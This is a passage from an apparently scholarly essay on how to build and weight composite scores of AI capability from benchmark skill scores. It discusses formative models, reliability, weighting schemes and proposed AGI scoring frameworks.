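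The tasks therefore required something to check all the constraints together, but that did not have to be the AI model. The cognitive diagnostic model now requires that the AI model be able to plan, and that either it or another program be able to check the plan.

A tool counts toward the composite only if the claim is about the model together with its tools, since the model alone still lacks the skill. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend evaluating the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose how a system works inside and its components may not be separable. They accept that this has a drawback for skill tests, because if a system can search the internet, a test of historical knowledge measures only searching, not memory. A tool can thus raise the success rate on whole tasks while changing what a skill score means.

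### Failure with every skill

Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and concluded that competence in sub-skills does not reliably lead to success on whole tasks. Many of their examples involve older models, but the gap also appears in newer tests. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) tests models as planners for agents on mobile phones. One part covers delegating work to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of a job. In that part, 14 models averaged 79.5% for choosing where to send the work, 77.2% for execution and 65.4% on a proxy for task success, but their joint rate was only 54.2%.

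Failures like these count against the assumption that a system with all the listed skills will succeed. The skills could still be required, because meeting a requirement does not guarantee success. They could also still contribute to success, since the same systems might have failed more often with weaker skills.

Small differences in reliability become large over many steps, which explains some of the failures. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing a 20-step task without error. If it also notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of its steps stay wrong, and its chance of completing the task rises to 82% (0.99²⁰). Consistent with this, Albayaydh and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, attributes the growth in task length mainly to better reliability and error recovery.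 It is therefore not enough to say that an agent "has" a skill without saying how reliably it performs it.

An agent may also lack a skill that is not on the list. Some agents in the TravelPlanner tests lost track of the overall task while pursuing a sub-goal. A developer could add the ability to stay on task as a fifth part of agentic capability or, if the capability is modelled as a formative latent variable, leave that ability in the disturbance term.

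Or the skill tests may have been too easy. In that case, the agent lacked part of what the developer meant by "tool use", and the tests measured a narrower skill. Albayaydh and colleagues note that high accuracy on single tool calls does not predict success on tasks that take several turns.

A record of every step would help tell these explanations apart. If steps fail about as often in whole tasks as in the skill tests, accumulated small errors may be enough to explain the failures. If steps fail more often in whole tasks, the skill tests were probably too easy or too different from the tasks. If nearly every step is correct in itself and the agent still misses the goal, the list of skills is incomplete.

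### Composite faculties in Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They call the other two, problem solving and social cognition, composite because each requires a system to apply several faculties together.

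Their account of problem solving combines the three relations. They call it a composite ability, which suggests that it has parts, and say that it "relies heavily on planning, reasoning, and in-context learning", which suggests that these are causes. They also list what it requires, including understanding the problem, retrieving relevant knowledge and carrying out a plan.

The proposed measurement is simpler, with separate tasks for each of the ten faculties. For problem solving, these could cover mathematical and algorithmic problems, everyday problems, unfamiliar patterns, and the discovery of new knowledge. The framework has no formula for calculating a problem-solving score from the scores for planning and reasoning. Social cognition also needs its own tests. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they named social cognition among five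 abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation and invited the public to design tests for them.

A faculty can therefore be composite in theory without being measured formatively. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile of the human sample on reasoning, learning and executive functions but at the 40th on problem-solving tasks. In this framework, that would be an interesting discovery, that the system cannot combine its abilities. If the problem-solving score were defined as the average of the other three, it would be 90 and would hide this weakness.

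The theory and the tasks fit together in what Kruasom calls a MIMIC model, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes":

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

yₖ = λₖη + εₖ

Here η is problem solving, the x's are the basic faculties, and yₖ is the score on problem-solving task k. The task scores are evidence about η that does not come from the faculties, so researchers can estimate the effects γ and could find that one is close to zero. Kruasom warns that a cause in a MIMIC model is not automatically a formative indicator. Reasoning could affect problem solving without being part of what "problem solving" means.

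Burnell and colleagues report a separate score for each of the ten faculties and no total. Each score is the percentage of people the system outperforms in a sample representing adults with at least an upper secondary education. Leaving out a total avoids double counting, because an average of all ten scores would count planning and reasoning under their own faculties and again through the problem-solving tasks.

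The profile has no separate entry for agentic capability. The framework puts planning under executive functions, tool use under generation, and error correction under metacognition. Keeping track of state draws on memory and on working memory, which the framework also puts under executive functions.

Even a profile can lead to an overly broad claim. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people below the median on memory need not be the people below it on attention. If a system were exactly at the median on all ten faculties, the share of people below it on every one would be about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) if the faculties were independent in humans, and 50% if they were perfectly correlated. The actual share depends on how the faculties correlate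 in people, which the profile does not show.

The framework also includes a hypothesis about requirements, that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. The authors acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate how the faculties relate to real-world performance. Tests of whole tasks could do this, and might show that tools can make up for some of the weaknesses.

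### Whether the skills themselves are reflective

All this assumes that each skill is a single ability that causes the answers to its items. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. People who develop psychological tests usually try to show that the attribute they want to measure causes the answers. According to Federiakin, benchmark developers seem to assume instead, usually without saying so, that their items cover all aspects of a quality, or at least a representative sample of them. This would explain why benchmarks are so long.

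On that assumption, a skill score estimates how much of a domain a system can handle. For example, tool-use skill could be defined as the share of tasks a system can complete in a very large bank involving calendars, databases, maps and image editors. A random sample of 100 tasks estimates this share with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, whether or not a single ability causes the results. The skill is then a composite of tasks. If the broad capability is also formative, the model is Type IV.

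The interchangeability criterion is of limited help here. A tester can swap one random sample of tasks for another and expect a similar score, even if the tasks have no common cause. But swapping calendar tasks for database tasks would change the mix of tasks in the domain, and so change what the score measures.

The tool-use results in *MobilePA-Bench* show how hard it can be to tell the parts of a capability from signs of a single skill. The 14 models averaged 87.3% on keeping track of what a request refers to, 81.0% on managing the user's intent, 72.1% on filling in the details of a tool call, 70.3% on planning steps that depend on one another, and 70.1% on handling boundaries. These could be five parts of tool use, or easier and harder signs of one skill. The averages can't settle this because they don't show whether the same models do well on all five. Correlations across models would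 help, although shared training could also produce them. One of the five is also a kind of planning, which the agentic example treated as a separate skill.

A single test item can also require several skills, as GSM8K word problems do. Jo and Wilson make the same point about questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues leave open whether a faculty's score should be a composite or a reflective measure. They say the simplest way to score a faculty is to aggregate the results from its tasks, which produces a composite. They also suggest an item-response model, which is reflective because it treats the answers as effects of an underlying ability.

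A developer who wants a Type II model can divide a varied skill into narrower ones, such as choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, until each set of items plausibly has one main cause. Dividing too far produces sets of nearly identical questions, which correlate very well but measure almost nothing of interest. A sensible place to stop is where practice on some of a skill's items also improves results on the others, including items that look quite different. If practice with calendars does not help with databases, "tool use" is probably a name for several skills, and the mix of items determines how much each skill counts.

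## From item responses to a broad score

After choosing the skills and writing their items, a developer turns the answers into a broad score in six steps. The developer fits a measurement model to each skill's items, estimates every system's skill scores and their errors, puts the scores on a common scale, chooses weights, combines the scores, and works out how uncertain the result is. These steps are enough if the broad capability is a composite. If it is a formative latent variable, the developer also needs data on outcomes that depend on it.

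### Estimating the skills

The simplest skill score is the share of items that a system gets right, which counts easy and hard items alike. An item-response model instead estimates each item's difficulty along with each system's ability. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a common version:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.702a(θ − b)))

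Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, so it serves as a loading. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Jo and Wilson compared accuracy with estimated ability and found that one model had the same accuracy on two benchmarks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions.

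In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in θ shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. Items also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate model to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, using results for 6,544 language models. The average discrimination was 1.933 in high school government and politics but only 0.158 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 items did not separate strong models from weak ones at all. If a system's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 96% with a discrimination of 1.933 and 57% with 0.158. A long test made up of low-discrimination items can therefore still give an imprecise score. The standard errors may also be too small, because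 they assume independent items, and a system that gets one question wrong may get related questions wrong for the same reason.

Running the same items again removes only some of the error in a score. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems support second-language teaching, runs each of its 1,000 tasks three times and adds the error from the choice of tasks to the error from variation between runs of the same task. Suppose a skill has 50 tasks, a system's expected score varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and single runs vary around each task's expected score with the same standard deviation. With three runs per task, the standard error of the average is √((0.09 + 0.09/3)/50) = 0.049. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 0.042, and reducing it further would require more tasks.

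### Putting the skills on a common scale

Raw scores on different benchmarks have different ranges. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of leading models scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and between 0.4 and 0.99 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Averaging the raw scores mixes differences in the models' skill with differences in the benchmarks' difficulty and spread of scores.

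Two common remedies are min-max normalisation and standardisation. Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so every skill's scores run from 0 to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that min-max normalisation still leaves skills with different variances, and that standardised scores are hard to compare over time if the mean and variance change. For example, if ten strong systems join a leaderboard, the older systems' standardised scores fall on average, even though none of them has got worse. Using the mean and standard deviation of a fixed reference group avoids this.

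Equal scores on different skills do not mean equal amounts of skill. Takayama and Shimizu set each subject's scale to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a reference group, and warn against comparing abilities directly across subjects. A system that scores 1 on both coding and experimental design is one standard deviation above the reference group's mean on each, but the whole group may be bad at experimental design.

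Ability estimates also depend on the scoring method. For 22 models, Takayama and Shimizu had both the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer and whether its chosen answer was right. Estimates based on right or wrong answers tended to be higher. If a developer scored coding one way and literature use the other way, part of the difference between the two scores would come from the method.

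A higher score also has to mean more of the construct on every benchmark. The definition of the construct has to determine which scores are reversed, even when the correlations are negative. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a composite of three benchmarks on refusing requests, in which the average correlation between benchmarks was −0.18 because stricter models scored higher on two and lower on the third. The paper reverses the third so that all three measure strictness, which is right if strictness is the construct. But if the construct is good judgement about refusals, and the third benchmark gives credit for answering harmless requests, reversing it would reward models for refusing those requests.

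### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the most common choice, but how much each area counts then depends on how the developer divides up the capability. If coding is one of four skills, splitting it into writing new code and fixing old code raises its share from one quarter to two fifths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges the same problem in a statistical model that estimates capability from benchmark averages, because splitting one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight.

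Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, propose giving less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resemble those of many others. They tested this by adding duplicate entries for existing benchmarks. The duplicates moved the 354 model configurations by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights, compared with 0.63 under the new rule. The rule barely improved predictions of how models would rank on other benchmarks, raising the average rank correlation from 0.799 to 0.802. It reduces the effect of duplicates on a ranking, but benchmarks with similar descriptions may still measure different parts of a capability.

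Experts can also set the weights. In budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 tokens among the skills, giving more to those they consider more important. This suits a composite because its weights are part of its definition, although another panel might choose different weights.

A third source of weights is regression on an outcome, such as the quality of finished research projects. The regression finds the weights that best predict this outcome in the sample. It needs many systems, and the weights become unstable when the skills are highly correlated. If two skills correlate at 0.95, the variance of each estimated weight is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Podsakoff (2011), in *Construct Measurement and Validation Procedures in MIS and Behavioral Research*, treat a more than tenfold increase in variance as a sign that an indicator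 with no significant effect may be redundant, but advise keeping it if it covers an essential aspect of the construct. Critics also object that a capability's meaning then changes with the choice of outcome.

Principal component analysis can set the weights without an outcome to predict. The first component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variance in the scores as possible, so it gives more weight to skills that correlate with the others. Suppose literature use, data analysis and coding all correlate at 0.6, while experimental design correlates with each of them at only 0.1. After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, the first three skills get 0.31 each and experimental design gets 0.08. But under a formative definition, a weak correlation with the other skills is no reason to give a skill less weight.

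The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Systems A and B from the earlier example both averaged 75, but A scored 90 on three skills and 30 on experimental design, while B scored 75 on all four. The table uses invented expert and regression weights and assumes the four scores have equal spreads.

| Source of weights | Literature use | Data analysis | Coding | Experimental design | A's score | B's score |
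| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75 | 75 |
| Experts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 66 | 75 |
| Regression | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 72 | 75 |
| First principal component | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 85 | 75 |

Paruolo and colleagues note that weights from principal components are hard to interpret and do not reflect the judgements behind an index. These weights may also predict no better than equal weights. In Lin and Lin's larger comparison, an equally weighted average of standardised scores had a rank correlation of 0.765 with the rankings on other benchmarks, compared with 0.652 for the first principal component. Much of that difference probably comes from missing data. Developers had reported only about 10% of the possible scores, and the principal component analysis replaced every missing score with an average. A similar one-dimensional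 method that used only the reported scores reached 0.779.

### Weights and actual influence

The weights in a composite score set how much of one skill makes up for a loss in another. If coding has twice the weight of literature use, one extra point of coding offsets the loss of two points of literature use. A skill's weight does not determine how much that skill explains the differences between systems' composite scores. One measure of this influence is the squared correlation between the skill and the composite.

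Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates staff on the average of three scores, for publications, teaching and administration. The scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9, or 78%, of the variance in the average, and each of the others for 1/9, or 11%. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, but the shares of uncorrelated scores must sum to 1.) The same thing would happen in a raw average of GPQA and HumanEval. HumanEval's range is about twice as wide as GPQA's, so HumanEval would have about four times the influence if the standard deviations differ in the same proportion and the scores are uncorrelated.

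Standardising the dean's scores removes this problem but not the effect of correlation. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlation with the average is 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the other two. By this measure, publications count for about a third as much as teaching.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) show in *Weights and importance in composite indicators* how to divide such a figure into two parts. They predict one score from the others and measure how strongly the unpredicted remainder relates to the composite. For teaching, 0.116 is specific to teaching and 0.541 is shared with administration. All of the 0.227 for publications is specific to publications. On its own, teaching therefore contributes about half as much as publications, even though its total influence is nearly three times as large.

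Becker and colleagues also search for weights that give each indicator its intended influence. The dean would need weights of 46% for publications and 27% for each of the other two indicators. But in many of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues studied, no set of non-negative weights gave the indicators their stated importance.

I doubt that a developer should usually adjust the weights to make each skill's influence on the ranking match its importance. If every system in a sample is equally good at coding, coding has no influence on their ranking, but it is still part of scientific capability, and a system that lost it would be worse. Adjusted weights also have to change whenever the sample does. It seems better to keep the weights that follow from the definition and report each skill's influence beside them.

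Negative correlations are a harder case. Becker and colleagues see them as a sign of a conceptual problem, and cite a sustainability index whose reviewers recommended showing conflicting indicators separately. The formative model allows negative correlations, as in the insurance agent's sales contacts. But when systems that are good at one skill tend to be bad at another, the differences partly cancel in the sum, and the composite hides a trade-off that users need to see.

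### The reliability of a composite

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance across systems that comes from real differences between them and not from measurement error. If the skill scores have independent errors, a composite's reliability is

1 − Σwⱼ²(1 − ρⱼ)σⱼ² / Var(c)

where ρⱼ is the reliability of skill score j, σⱼ² is its variance, and Var(c) is the variance of the composite. The sum in the numerator is the error that the skills pass upward.

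Suppose a narrower capability, computational research, consists of literature use, data analysis and coding. The three scores are standardised, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Any equal weights give the same reliability, so let each weight be 1. The error variance of the sum is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. If each pair of scores correlates at 0.5, the variance of the sum is 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, and its reliability is 1 − 0.7/6 = 0.88. If the scores are uncorrelated, the variance is 3 and the reliability is 1 − 0.7/3 = 0.77.

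A composite score has the same amount of error whether or not the skills in it are correlated. Correlated skills make the composite more reliable only because systems that are strong on one skill tend to be strong on the others, which spreads the totals further apart.

van Riel and colleagues use an equivalent formula that starts from a table of the correlations between skills, with the reliabilities on its diagonal. Their instructions fill the rest of the table with correlations already corrected for measurement error. In this example, that would give a reliability of 1.05, which is impossible, so the table needs the uncorrected correlations.

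A reliability of 0.88 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual systems. With weights of one third, the composite has a standard error of √0.7/3 = 0.28. The difference between two systems has a standard error of 0.39, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.77. The composite's standard deviation is 0.82, so two systems have to be almost one standard deviation apart before the tester can be confident which is better.

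The errors may also be correlated across skills. A prompt format that a system handles poorly can lower all its skill scores at once. If the errors in the example correlate at 0.3, the reliability falls from 0.88 to 0.82. These figures don't account for uncertainty about the weights. A developer can address that by recalculating the ranking with other defensible weights and reporting which positions change.

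### Consistency among items and among skills

Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, depends on how strongly the parts of a score correlate. For the three skills above, alpha is 0.75 if they correlate at 0.5 and zero if they are uncorrelated, even though the composite's reliability when they are uncorrelated is 0.77. Alpha underestimates reliability here because it counts variance that the parts do not share as error. A system's coding skill is part of its ability to do computational research even if it is unrelated to its skill in using literature.

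Internal consistency is a sensible check for the items of one skill, where disagreement suggests that the items are noisy or do not all measure the same ability. MacKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend an internal consistency above 0.70 for reflective items, but do not apply the test to dimensions that form a second-order construct.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) illustrates how the intended claim determines what counts as error. It reports a composite of four safety benchmarks, each run with four scaffolds (the software and instructions around a model). The generalisability coefficient, which measures how well models' positions would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds, was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. It would rise to an estimated 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds.

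This analysis treats the four benchmarks as a random sample from a larger set, so it counts a model's uneven performance across them as error. That is appropriate for a claim about safety in general, which the result does little to support. But if the composite is meant to cover only these four benchmarks, the unevenness is part of what the score summarizes, so the low coefficient does not show that their average is badly measured.

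### Why a formative latent variable needs outcomes

So far, the broad capability has been a composite. If its weights are fixed, a developer can calculate it from the skill scores alone. If the developer instead estimates the weights by fitting a model, *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* requires the composite to be connected to at least one variable outside it, because otherwise many sets of weights would fit equally well.

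A formative latent variable needs more because of its disturbance:

ξ = γ₁η₁ + γ₂η₂ + γ₃η₃ + γ₄η₄ + ζ

Suppose we have perfect scores for the four skills and nothing else. One analyst says that all four count equally toward the broad score, while another says that only coding counts and that ζ is very large. No data on the skills could refute either, because both analysts predict the same skill scores.

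Now add an outcome, the quality of the research that each system produces, and use it to set the units of ξ, so that y₁ = ξ + e₁. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y₁ = γ₁η₁ + γ₂η₂ + γ₃η₃ + γ₄η₄ + (ζ + e₁)

This is an ordinary regression, so it can estimate the weights, but it estimates only the combined variance of ζ and e₁. If that variance is 0.5, the skills may leave out a large part of scientific capability, or the quality ratings may be noisy.

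A second outcome can separate the variance of ζ from the noise in the quality ratings. Let y₂ be the share of a system's findings that other teams can reproduce, with y₂ = λξ + e₂, and suppose every skill's effect on y₂ is half its effect on y₁. Then λ is 0.5. The unexplained parts of the two outcomes share only ζ, so their covariance is λVar(ζ). If this covariance is 0.1, the variance of ζ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the other 0.3 of the unexplained variance is noise in the quality ratings.

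The data can now also contradict the model. For example, if coding affected y₂ half as much as y₁, but literature use affected y₂ twice as much as y₁, no single ξ could account for both outcomes.

This requires e₁ and e₂ to be uncorrelated and neither outcome to affect the other directly. If the same lenient judges rated both, their leniency would look like a hidden part of scientific capability. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) state the general requirement that a construct must have direct effects on at least two distinct observed variables or reflective constructs for its error term to be identified. Bollen and Davis (2009), in *Two Rules of Identification for Structural Equation Models*, prove that a rule of this kind, which they call the 2+ emitted paths rule, is necessary, though it is not sufficient.

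Bollen and Bauldry estimated such a model for 483 Americans, with perceived health as the construct. The three formative indicators were a visit to the doctor because of illness and two periods of hospitalisation or disability. The two outcomes were people's rating of their health and their satisfaction with it. The indicators explained 19% of the variance in perceived health, and the disturbance accounted for the other 81%. MacKenzie and colleagues suggest that a disturbance should account for no more than half of the variance. If the disturbance for a broad AI capability were as large as 81%, the capability would need a longer list of skills or a narrower name.

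### When something else affects the capability

A researcher might want to know how training compute affects scientific capability, or how that capability affects research quality. Many studies of second-order constructs answer such questions with partial least squares, which calculates each construct as a weighted sum of its indicators. Sarstedt, Hair and colleagues (2019), in *How to Specify, Estimate, and Validate Higher-Order Constructs in PLS-SEM*, describe repeated indicators and two-stage estimation as prominent methods in applied research.

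The repeated-indicators method uses every item twice, once for its skill and once for the broad capability. If there are four skills with ten items each, the capability has all forty items as indicators. The method needs only one round of estimation, but a skill with more items can count for more. For example, if 400 of 700 items test coding and all items have equal weight, coding makes up 57% of the capability. A benchmark that reports overall accuracy across all its items has the same weakness.

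A more serious problem arises when the researcher adds a cause of the capability, such as compute. The capability score is a weighted sum of items, and so are the skill scores s₁ to s₄. The capability score is therefore, exactly or very nearly, a weighted sum of the skill scores. The model then has to estimate

capability = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + v₃s₃ + v₄s₄ + β × compute + error

The skill scores already explain all the variance on the left, so the best estimate of β is zero, however much compute helps.

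This zero means only that compute affects the score entirely through the skills. If one unit of compute raises the four skills by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and each skill has a weight of 0.25, it raises the score by 0.2. Another version of the method recovers this effect by drawing arrows from compute to the skills and adding up the indirect effects.

The two-stage method also avoids the problem, by first estimating the skill scores without the broad capability in the model and then using those scores as the capability's indicators. In the second stage, the skills and compute are no longer competing predictors of the capability. But the skill scores still contain measurement error, which makes the estimated effects too small.

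van Riel and colleagues add a third stage to correct for this error. They first estimate the skills and record their reliabilities, then build the composite and calculate its reliability, and finally estimate the effects again with that reliability built in. The correction divides an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

The comparison used a constructed dataset in which one variable affected a composite with a strength of 0.400, and the composite affected an outcome with a strength of 0.600. The correlations in the data matched the true model exactly, so any wrong estimate was due to the method and not to chance. The repeated indicators method estimated the first effect at 0.000 and attributed 100% of the composite's variance to its parts. For the same effect, the alternative version gave 0.333, the two-stage method 0.335 and the three-stage method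 0.400.

The correction can be checked by hand. The loadings in the simulation give a reliability of about 0.813 for the cause and 0.862 for the composite, and 0.335 / √(0.813 × 0.862) = 0.400. The three-stage method is therefore consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, provided the model is right. Its estimates are not more certain, though. Its 95% interval for the first effect, 0.193 to 0.597, was wider than the two-stage interval of 0.167 to 0.503.

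The choice of method also changed the results in real data from 200 supermarket customers. The estimated effect of a shop's logistics on its image was 0.602 with the two-stage method and 0.656 with the three-stage method. The repeated-indicators method gave merchandise a much larger weight in the shop's image than staff (0.579 against 0.390), while the three-stage method gave them closer weights (0.509 and 0.480).

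A developer who only wants to report a composite score for each system can skip the third stage. It corrects estimated relationships across many systems but does not make any single system's score more accurate.

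## How AGI, agentic and scientific scores are put together

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a score from 0% to 100% for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. A grader decides which tasks on a long list a system can do, each success earns a fixed number of percentage points, and the points add up to the AGI score. They do not estimate the weights from data or use an item-response model.

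### Pass marks, caps and ten domains

The list groups tasks into narrow abilities, and these into ten broad domains worth 10 points each. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for commonsense, science, social science, history and culture. To earn the two points for commonsense, a system must exceed 85% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 80% on a test of ordinary moral judgement. There is no partial credit, so a system that improves from 84% to 86% on PIQA can gain two points, but gains nothing more by reaching 99%.

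Science has a different rule. The tests are Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American high-school students take for college credit. A top grade in one subject earns one point, and top grades in any two earn both points. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to test for appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. The rule treats the three subjects as interchangeable, as a reflective model would, but in a reflective model all three results would count, so failing biology would lower the estimate for a system.

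The sizes of the domains also produce some odd weights. The speed domain has ten abilities worth one point each, so moving a mouse pointer quickly counts as much as planning, which is worth one of the ten points for reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a pass on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they want graders to use the best tests available at the time. This makes the score hard to inflate with one leaked dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders can therefore reach different totals for the same system.

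The paper scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
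| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These results are from October 2025. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no newer systems, although anyone could have graded one since. The 57% therefore does not show what the best systems can do now.

### A human theory without its general factor

The ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from about a century of factor analyses of cognitive tests. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes its three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities in the middle, and a general factor called *g* at the top. The theory includes *g* because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. All the arrows run downward, from *g* to the narrow abilities, as in a Type I model.

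The AGI score keeps the two lower levels but replaces *g* with a sum:

AGI score = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀

where each dⱼ is the number of points earned in one domain. There are no loadings and no disturbance, so the total is a composite. Each domain is also a sum of its narrow abilities, whereas in the human theory it is a common factor behind them.

The choice between a composite score and a model with *g* at the top affects how we interpret progress. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Gaining these abilities makes a system more generally intelligent by definition if the composite includes them, but in a model with *g* at the top, its general ability could stay the same.

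Dropping *g* seems reasonable to me, because a sum of domains fits a definition based on versatility better than a common factor does. Nobody could have estimated a general factor from only two systems anyway, because two points always lie on a straight line. But Hendrycks and colleagues also present CHC as the most empirically validated model of human cognition. That evidence can support their choice of domains, at least for humans, but not the total, because the factor analyses found a different structure at the top.

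The domains also overlap, so equal weights don't give them equal influence on the total. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4's lost points in reading and writing to its small context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and its imprecise working memory. Working memory therefore affects the total through at least two domains, which raises its effective weight above 10%.

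The paper's own account of intelligence does not quite match a sum either, because it compares a mind to an engine whose overall power depends on its weakest components. If the weakest domain set the total, GPT-5 would score zero, as it does on long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes a family of alternatives to the plain average, including rules between these extremes such as the geometric mean. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total "could be misleading" because a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one session to the next. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile.

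### Weights taken from human loadings

Reynolds objects to the equal weights because some abilities seem more central to intelligence than others. His alternative is

wⱼ = m g̃ⱼ + (1 − m) s̃ⱼ

Here g̃ⱼ is domain j's loading on *g* in studies of people, divided by the sum of all ten loadings. The term s̃ⱼ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on that domain, scaled in the same way. Reynolds would vary m between 0.6 and 0.9, so most of each weight comes from the loadings.

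He also gives one illustrative set of weights. With these weights, a model's new score in each domain is the domain's weight multiplied by the share of its points that the model earned in the 2025 results. For example, GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, which has a weight of 14, so its new reasoning score is 70% of 14, or 9.8.

| Domain | Reynolds's weight | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
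| General knowledge | 13 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Reading and writing | 12 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Working memory | 12 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Visual processing | 8 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 8 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Speed | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **29.8** | **63.9** |

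Reweighting raises GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64 and GPT-4's from 27 to about 30, because both models did well in knowledge, which gained weight, and badly in storage and speed, which lost weight. Reynolds suggests that equal weighting is essentially harmless if the two methods' scores differ by less than 5 points, and that a gap of more than 10 indicates an uneven profile. GPT-5's gap of 7 falls between these thresholds.

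Reynolds's weight for long-term memory storage is strange. His main example of what is wrong with equal weights is a system that cannot retain anything new, which he says is missing "something constitutive". Yet he reduces the weight of storage from 10% to 7%, which raises the highest possible score for such a system from 90 to 93. He gives more weight, 8%, to auditory processing, which he elsewhere calls peripheral. Part of the explanation is that in CHC, storage and retrieval are a single broad ability, which Reynolds splits in two. Their combined weight falls from 20% under equal weights to 14%, the same as reasoning.

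The formula makes this hard to correct. Suppose storage has 6% of the total loadings and m is 0.8. Bringing its weight back to 10% would require a judged structural importance, s̃, of (10 − 0.8 × 6)/0.2 = 26% of the total.

The underlying problem is that loadings and weights represent different things. A domain's loading on *g* describes how strongly differences in general ability show up in that domain. It does not describe what happens to someone who lacks the ability altogether, and nearly everyone in the human studies could form new memories. An ability can therefore be indispensable and still have a modest loading. The loadings also come from people, whose ability profiles are not much like that of a system with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

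Loadings would be the wrong weights even if the aim were to estimate *g*. If the domains correlate only because of *g*, and all scores are standardised, the best linear estimate of *g* weights each domain in proportion to λ/(1 − λ²), where λ is the domain's loading. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 give weights of 2.22 and 0.67, so the first domain counts 3.3 times as much as the second. Weights proportional to the loadings would make it count only 1.6 times as much.

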